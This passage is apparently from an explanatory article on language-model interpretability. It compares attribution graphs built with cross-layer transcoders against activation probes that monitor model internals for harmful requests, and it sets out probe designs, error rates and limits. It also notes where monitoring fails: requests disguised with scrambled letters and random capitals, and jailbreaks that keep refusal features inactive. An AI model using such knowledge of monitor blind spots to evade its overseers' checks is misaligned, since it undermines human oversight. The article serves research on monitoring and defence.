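# Attribution graphs for single prompts and always-on monitoring of language model internals

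## What do attribution graphs and internal monitors each look at?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, the concepts that became active inside the model and the output, and its arrows show how strongly each node contributed to the next. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work on the inside, build these graphs to understand a model. An internal monitor is a detector that AI companies run while a model serves users, to stop misuse. It checks the numbers the model computes internally for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a weapon. Both tools use the same internal numbers, but an expert can take hours to read a graph, while a monitor has to score every request with almost no extra computation.

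### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from the lists, computes something and adds its result back in. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. It does no processing of its own but carries information between layers. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later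 ones, unless one of them removes it.

Attention layers move information from one token to another. In the question "How do I make a bomb?", the model can connect "make" and "bomb" only by copying information from the residual stream of the earlier word into that of the later one. MLP layers work on each token separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's residual stream, becomes more active the higher that sum is, and adds its own pattern to the stream.

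The multipliers in all these sums are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user and request. Activations are the values the model computes when it runs on a particular text, so they are new for each text and each token in it. A probe works on activations. An attribution graph uses both activations and weights, since the strength of an arrow depends on how active its source was on this prompt and on the weights that connect the source to the target.

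### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons seldom stand for a single concept, so a monitor usually can't detect the concept of bombs by watching one neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *NeuronScope* (2026) still starts from the premise that today's language models have them.

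The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. The overlap rarely causes confusion because most concepts are absent from most texts. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, rarely appear together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, compares such a model to a compressed copy of a much larger network in which each neuron has one meaning. The residual stream is crowded too. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

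Much of the evidence for superposition comes from very small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced polysemantic neurons in such networks, and presents that finding as likely to carry over to real models but the finer geometry as much less certain. Superposition may also not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on/off neuron that has to predict the next token in four situations, each with a different right answer. If the neuron responds to one situation, the network gets that one right and guesses among three answers the rest of the time. If it responds to two, the network always guesses between two answers. The second arrangement has the lower average error (about 0.7 against 0.8 on the standard measure), so training favours a neuron with two meanings even without superposition.

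Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons instead of individual neurons. They train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of many components, with a penalty that keeps most components at zero on any given text. Each component, called a feature, is active on few inputs and often matches a concept that a person can describe. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. People or other models label a feature by summarising what the texts on which it is active have in common, so a label such as "bomb" is approximate and can miss detail.

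A transcoder uses this idea to imitate a computation rather than describe activations. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it as a wide, sparse replacement for one MLP layer that takes the same input and learns to produce the same output using features. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Only about a hundred of its features are active at each token. Replacing the MLP layers this way lets a researcher work out which features contributed to which others, and by how much.

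Learned features may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they mostly looked at the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues instead measured the neurons' own activity in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They used a grammar test that checks whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents". They kept a small set of neurons at their normal values, set the others to their average, and checked whether "are" still had the higher probability. With a better method for ranking the neurons, around 200 were enough for an almost perfect result. Neurons are also part of the model itself, whereas any learned substitute leaves some of the computation unexplained. However, the neurons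 in a small set that produces a behaviour may not each have one clear meaning, and most work on attribution graphs still uses features.

### One harmful request, seen both ways

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024, "How do I make a bomb?" The model refused, with a reply that began with "I". The attribution graph traces that word back to the prompt. The token "bomb" activated a cluster of features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, combined with others for requests and for dialogue between a human and an assistant, activated a cluster for harmful requests and refusals, which raised the probability of "I". Each link is a hypothesis,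 because the graph describes a substitute for the model. Researchers can test a link by suppressing a group of features in the original model and observing what changes.

An activation probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The engineers collect prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, run the model on them and record the activations at a layer near the middle. Then they fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a token's activations by a learned weight, adds up the products and averages over the tokens. A probe like this for weapons would turn the question about the bomb into one number, say 0.97. If the number is above a threshold, the company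 can block the answer or send the request for a closer check. The probe adds only a little arithmetic, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

The probe's score of 0.97 comes without an explanation. It means that the activations resemble those of the harmful prompts in the training set, and a historian's question about wartime bombing might resemble them too and get the same score. The score also doesn't show whether the model used the information that the probe detected. The graph has intermediate steps, which someone who doubts it can check one by one.

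### Local, global and streaming

A finding about a model's internals is *local* if it concerns one output on one prompt, and *global* if it holds for all inputs. A method is *streaming* if it gives a result at each token as the model processes it, using only the tokens up to that point.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* has a good example of the difference between local and global findings. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain later feature. This local finding doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish surname feature is active in some texts without the later one. Answering these questions for every text requires either testing a great many texts or reading the connection from the weights, which are the same for every text.

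A probe is streaming, meaning that it can score a token's activations as soon as the model has processed that token, then update a running total. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on what users send and left the model's own answers to later work. But they also give a way to update one of their more elaborate designs with little computation per new token, so the computation needed is no obstacle to scoring an answer while the model writes it. The probe does not explain why the score is high at any token. It is also not global in the sense above, because its accuracy is known only for the kinds of text on which someone has measured it, even though its weights are the same for every request.

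An attribution graph explains how a model arrived at an output token, and it can't be streamed because researchers build it by tracing backwards from that token. The token has to be settled before the tracing can start, and the next token needs its own graph. Faster computers would help with that, but reading the graph is harder. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) put the human effort at a few hours per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a monitor with that success rate would be of little use, however fast it ran.

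### How to count a monitor's mistakes

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. It also flagged 6.71% of harmless cybersecurity questions, which look much like attacks. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases were tested.

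Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. To balance the two, Kramár and colleagues weight the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they are. If 1% of harmless requests score higher than every harmful request and the rest score lower, the AUROC is 0.99, yet any threshold that flags fewer than 1% of harmless requests misses every harmful one.

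None of these measures accounts for the base rate, the share of all cases that really are harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is an attack. With a false positive rate of 0.7% and a miss rate of 8.58%, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests. It would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 78 would be genuine. If one request in 100 were an attack, more than half of the same probe's alarms would be genuine. Companies that serve ordinary users are probably much closer to the first case, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

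### From graphs to monitors

An attribution graph helps explain why a model responded as it did to a single prompt. A probe gives only a score, but it runs faster and can cover more requests. The question is whether researchers can use what they learn from explaining single prompts to build a monitor that runs on every request.

Researchers could try to extend attribution graphs from single prompts to always-on monitoring in four ways. The most direct is to have a classifier judge the graphs' structure, with no person reading them. Researchers can also pool the findings from many prompts and keep the steps that recur, hoping that these hold for prompts nobody has traced. A third option is to use a graph once to find a feature that matters, then monitor only that feature, which takes about as much compute as a probe. The fourth is to read the connections between features directly from the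 model's weights, without using prompts. A more modest option is to rely on a monitor that needs little compute and use graphs only after an alarm, when there is one request to explain and more time to explain it.

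## How does an attribution graph explain one output, and what does it miss?

The attribution graph for the bomb question describes a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it can be no more accurate than the substitute. Ameisen and colleagues build the substitute by first training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to imitate the model's MLP layers on all kinds of text. Then, for each prompt, they correct the substitute and freeze parts of it so that it reproduces the original model exactly. They developed the method on a small 18-layer research model and also applied it to Haiku.

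### Training the substitute

A CLT has a set of features for each layer of the model. At layer ℓ, an encoder matrix reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values as they are. The value before this step is the feature's pre-activation. Decoder matrices then turn the active features into an estimate of what the original MLP layer would have output:

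$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so the estimate for layer 5 adds up contributions from features at layers 1 to 5.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the estimates and the true MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$, added up over all layers:

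$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

The sparsity loss penalises active features:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and $\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \|$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating feature i's decoder vectors. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and c controls how quickly it does so. A very active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a fairly active one, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features.

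The replacement model uses the CLT in place of the MLP layers, while the attention layers work as usual. The CLT's estimates slightly distort the input to later layers. The CLT saw no such input in training, so errors build up from layer to layer. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and with it the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens from this test, keeping only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out that the 18-layer model is relatively small. Still, a replacement model that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer.

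### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

The local replacement model closes this gap for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and the CLT's errors. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, and a head's pattern is how it divides its attention, at each token, among that token and all earlier ones. The normalisation denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its scale steady before a layer reads it. The error at each layer and token is the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. The researchers then fix the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values and add the errors back as constants.

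The local replacement model now matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't measure the quality of the CLT. A local replacement model built from an untrained CLT would match just as well, with the errors supplying nearly all of the activations. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

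Freezing also makes the effects between features simple to calculate. In the frozen substitute model, a feature's effect on a later feature's pre-activation is proportional to how active the earlier feature is, as long as no other feature lies between them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that applies the method to models with up to 14 billion parameters. They explain that a single backward pass from a target feature gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it, whereas older methods relied on slow experiments or rough estimates. These effects are exact only for the substitute model, not for the original.

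### Computing the arrows

The errors get nodes of their own in the graph, alongside the tokens, features and outputs. An arrow, or edge, from a source s to a target t has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Some routes run straight along the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads with their patterns frozen. The pre-activation of a feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

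$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

In a toy example, feature T receives input from features P and Q on the same token, and from feature R on an earlier token through one attention head. The strength of the edge from R to T is R's activation times a fixed weight times the share of attention the head gives to R's token.

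| Source of input to T | Activation | Fixed weight | Edge when attention is 0.25 | Edge when attention is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (direct) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Q (direct) | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| R (through attention) | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.16 |
| Pre-activation of T | | | 1.6 | 3.16 |

On the first prompt, T's pre-activation is 1.6 and P is its main cause. Suppose that on another prompt the three sources are just as active, but the head's attention weight on R's token is 0.9. R then becomes the main cause and T's pre-activation nearly doubles, although the model's weights are unchanged. The graph for the second prompt would show the stronger edge from R, but not why the head attended more to that token. P's virtual weight of 0.6 would be the same on any prompt.

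### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that matter most for the output. They convert each edge to a share by dividing its absolute value by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. In the first column of the toy example, P's share is 60% (1.2 out of 2.0), Q's is 10% and R's is 30%. Q counts as an influence even though it pushes T down, because the shares use absolute values.

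Indirect influence comes from multiplying shares along a path. If T supplies half of the input to an output token, P has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on that token by way of T. To cover paths of every length at once, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares into a matrix M and compute

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where M² covers paths of two steps, M³ paths of three, and so on. They score each node by its influence on the output tokens, giving likelier tokens more weight, and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence. Among those nodes they keep the edges that account for about 98% of what is left. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

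The cost of pruning shows up in the completeness score. It measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from features and tokens that are still in the graph, as opposed to errors and pruned nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt about a made-up organisation's acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
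| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough for a person to understand leaves out much of the computation. Analysts simplify it further by grouping similar features into supernodes by hand.

### An acronym, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in a different form or context. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three features into a supernode. The features for each word activate features for saying its first letter in the right position. These lead to features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score of "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym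 that already has its N. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph doesn't show because it holds those patterns fixed.

To test the graph, the researchers flipped the activation of every feature in one supernode to its negative in the original model and measured how the other features changed. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph. Suppressing "say _A" at the same strength barely affected the output, perhaps partly because that supernode had only one feature while "say D_" had six. Suppressing "say _A" at five times the strength did change the output.

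These tests are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns frozen during the experiments and chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output. They also point out that the tests will almost always confirm a direct edge, because the edge and the experiment measure the same fixed connection. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will weaken B more or less automatically, so the real test is whether C weakens too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most trust in changes to the model's output. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph for this prompt includes Texas features as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

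Even a successful experiment may confirm only the rough outline of a graph's explanation. Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph shows it computing the last digit and the approximate size separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, as if they were 6 and 6, but Haiku answered 91.

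### How well the graphs match the model

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. A CLT for Haiku, which is a larger model, had three times as many features (30 million) but a higher error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

A related measure, the replacement score, is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that travels along paths without error nodes. It is stricter than completeness because a single error node disqualifies a path. For one prompt from a patent text, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer instead, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score was much lower (0.37). More recent changes to the training have brought smaller gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets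 the number of active features vary between layers while keeping the total at 360 per token. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with a fixed number per layer.

These scores measure how much of the graph consists of features, so a graph could score well while describing the wrong mechanism. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the feature pairs identically. Part of that agreement is probably built in, for the reason given above about direct edges.

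A harder test makes the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compares the effects on later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The discrepancies grew significantly over later layers. The direction drifted gradually, but the size could be very inaccurate, and larger CLTs did worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators are the cause, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the replacement model doesn't. An arrow between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

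### Where the model looks

Some graphs leave out the step that a reader wants explained. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Predicting the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word is called induction. The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", which shows that the model copied the name, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

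Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. In the graph, the answer comes from the letter "B" in the list of options and the tokens after it. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct, because that choice went through the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made the graphs "essentially useless".

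Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offered a partial repair. A head decides how much attention one token gives another by computing a score from the residual streams at both. Each residual stream is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features, one on each token:

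$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left( v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \right)$$

Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the attending token, $x_k$ is the residual stream at the token it may attend to, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions of the two features. The full sum also has terms for constants and errors. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and a fixed interaction of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so a reader can trace an edge to the heads that contribute to it, and then to the pairs of features that contribute to those heads' attention.

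In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues selected between 3% and 10% of the model's heads and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in those heads' attention computation. Haiku then suggested generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C.

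They also found an unexpected mechanism. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads responded when the colour fitted the fruit and a different set when it didn't, whereas the natural guess is that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. The features on "banana" that fed into the answer looked much alike in both cases, so a graph without attention couldn't have shown the difference. Changing the colour features that these heads used was enough to flip the answer from yes to no.

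This fix has drawbacks. In a CLT graph, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split activations into features without imitating a computation. They train one for the residual stream at each layer, so every edge crosses a single layer. However, effects that pass through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only very close to the prompt being studied. The method also explains each token's attention score separately, although tokens compete for a head's attention. Finding out why a head ignored a token still takes manual work. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes hid part of how the "correct answer" features arose.

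Other researchers have tried to simplify attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so that each token looks at few others. Explaining 90% of the attention behind an edge then took 16.1 times fewer token pairs within a head and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the graphs describe the retrained model, so explaining a deployed model this way would require deploying the retrained version. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention with sparse units and the MLP layers with transcoders, and recovers the whole induction mechanism in a two-layer model. That model was too simple to show much else. As of late 2025, Hanna and colleagues still listed attention among the main gaps in transcoder graphs.

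### What the transcoder fails to reconstruct

Error nodes can leave even more of the computation unexplained than frozen attention does. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for an Office macro that searches files for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and random capitals. Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace the refusal to its trigger. The CLT had been trained on ordinary text, which was very different from this request.

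This may be the most worrying gap for monitoring. Attackers disguise their requests, so the requests that most need an explanation are likely to have the least informative graphs. A probe may also do worse on unusual text, but it reads the original activations and doesn't need a transcoder to reconstruct them.

Larger CLTs reduce the errors, but each increase in size helps less. Some of the error could also arise because CLTs imitate a computation, which may be harder than describing its result. The evidence on this is mixed. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), transcoders did strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. *DifFRACT* (2026) made a similar comparison in an image generator and found transcoders as good as SAEs or slightly better at the same sparsity.

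### Features that stay inactive

An attribution graph contains only active features, but sometimes the model produces an output because a feature was inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that make it decline a question, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but those features don't appear in the graph by default.

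Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so researchers need a way to choose among them. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active in at least one of the two. This works when there is an obvious prompt to compare with. To study a jailbreak that succeeds by keeping refusal features inactive, an analyst would need a similar request that the model refused.

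### Do CLTs skip steps?

CLTs are appealing partly because they make graphs shorter. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a set of per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced the chain with features at layer 1. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. Some of the repetition in the longer graphs occurs only because the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph hid. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the CLT misrepresents it.

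*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that training can reward such shortcuts. The sparsity loss depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. Suppose a feature writes to its own layer with a vector of length 1. If it also writes to the next layer with the same strength, the joint length rises to about 1.41 (the square root of 2). Using a second feature for that write would bring the total to 2. The tanh further reduces the penalty for the extra write once the feature is strongly active. The CLT can therefore lower its loss by having early features produce the outputs of later layers directly.

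In a network with four on/off inputs, the first layer might compute whether the first two inputs differ and whether the last two differ, and the second layer might check whether both pairs differ. A CLT could reproduce the second layer's output perfectly using first-layer features that detect the right combinations of inputs, but the graph would then show one step where the network takes two. The paper demonstrates this kind of mismatch in a small Boolean network with a known mechanism. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different explanations of the same behaviour.

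One objection is that four on/off inputs have only 16 combinations, which are easy to memorise. Language has far too many combinations for that, so a CLT may have to learn the intermediate steps after all. Also, no one knows the true mechanism in a real language model, so when the two kinds of transcoder disagree, the per-layer version could be showing a step that the model doesn't take. Ameisen and colleagues compared changes in the original model and the substitute, and found that the two kinds were about equally faithful in direction, while the errors of the largest per-layer transcoders grew slightly faster over several layers. CLT graphs also show intermediate steps in some cases, such as Texas between Dallas and Austin.

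Per-layer transcoders have a similar weakness. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a tiny network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, because memorising it needed fewer active features. The network itself treated that input like any other. Olah removed most of the problem by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the network does. He calls the results very preliminary, and expects that matching these responses perfectly in a real model would be undesirable because of superposition.

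Olah argues that how a transcoder gets the right output matters, because a mechanism different from the model's can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and the inputs that worry a safety team are often unfamiliar. The dispute over CLTs is unresolved, but it suggests how to read their graphs. If a graph shows an intermediate step, and changing that step in the original model has the predicted effect, the model probably uses it. The model may also use steps that the graph doesn't show, because the CLT may have skipped them.

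### A test on a known mechanism

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on a task that researchers had already explained by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons in its MLP layers that raise the probability of years after the starting year and lower the probability of earlier ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, of which 79 were active per token on average. The replacement model matched GPT-2 Small on 59% of tokens.

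The graph ran mostly from the "11" of the starting year to the final position, as it should. Many of the most influential features favoured larger numbers, and Goodfire found them without the laborious experiments of the earlier work. The details matched less well. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 90. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. A fairly influential one promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, and another favoured even years after odd ones.

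Goodfire can't fully explain the differences. The company measured each feature's effect on its own, which leaves out how features work together. It also chose all the features from the graph of a single prompt, the one about 1711. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from many prompts might filter out the distracting features.

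## How does a monitor of internal activations run on every request?

An activation probe does a little arithmetic on activations the model has already computed, so it needs no transcoder or tracing. A model with 70 billion weights multiplies by nearly all of them once per token. If its residual stream holds 8,000 numbers per token, a linear probe on one layer adds 8,000 multiplications per token, roughly one for every nine million the model performs.

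The usual alternative, having a second language model read every request, can double the cost of serving users if the second model is as capable as the first. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes are over 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models used for comparison. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, are about a million times cheaper. Both figures assume that the monitored model is running anyway.

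### From token scores to one alarm

A probe first turns the activations at each token into a score. A request can have ten tokens or a million, so the probe also needs a rule for combining these scores, and much of its accuracy depends on that rule. The linear mean probe takes the average. If $x_j$ stands for the activations at token j, w for the learned weights and n for the number of tokens, its score is

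$$f_{mean} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

The probe adds a learned constant and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A value above the operator's threshold raises an alarm.

Averaging over the whole request dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. The exponential moving average (EMA) probe uses the same weights but gives recent tokens more influence:

$$m_j = \alpha\, w^{\top} x_j + (1-\alpha)\, m_{j-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0, \qquad f_{EMA} = \max_j m_j$$

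Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each token counts half as much as the one after it. The final score is the highest value the moving average reaches in the request.

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small MLP first converts the activations at each token into a new list of numbers, $y_j$. The probe then computes

$$f_{attn} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(q_h^{\top} y_j)\,(v_h^{\top} y_j)}{\sum_{j} \exp(q_h^{\top} y_j)}$$

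The learned vector $v_h$ gives each token a score, and $q_h$ determines the weight of that score. The probe's H heads are separate from the monitored model's attention heads.

The max of rolling means, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced for probes, averages the scores in every window of k neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues combine it with an attention probe. For one head, with $v_j$ as the score of token j and $a_j = \exp(q^{\top} y_j)$ as its weight, the calculation is

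$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} a_j}, \qquad f_{roll} = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

Their window is ten tokens long, and they use ten heads by default.

A made-up example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, suspicious tokens score 4, and a combined score above 0 raises an alarm. The attention probe gives a suspicious token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The rolling mean weights the ten tokens in each window equally. The harmful passage is ten suspicious tokens in a row.

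| Probe | Harmful passage in 20 tokens | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | One stray suspicious token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 1.5 | −0.95 | −0.995 |
| EMA | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Attention | 3.8 | −0.16 | −0.90 |
| Max of rolling means | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

All four probes catch the harmful passage in the short text. In the long text, the linear mean and the attention probe miss it because 990 harmless tokens outweigh it. The EMA probe catches it but also raises a false alarm over a single stray token. Only the rolling mean gets all three cases right, though a run of misleading tokens would also trigger a false alarm.

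All four designs can run token by token. The linear mean needs a running total and a count, and the EMA needs its latest value and its highest so far. The rolling mean needs the scores and weights of the last ten tokens, plus the highest average so far. The attention probe looks harder, since each new token changes the weight of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs only its current average $A_n$ and the running sum of the weights, $Z_n$. When a token with weight $a_{n+1}$ and score $v_{n+1}$ arrives, the update is

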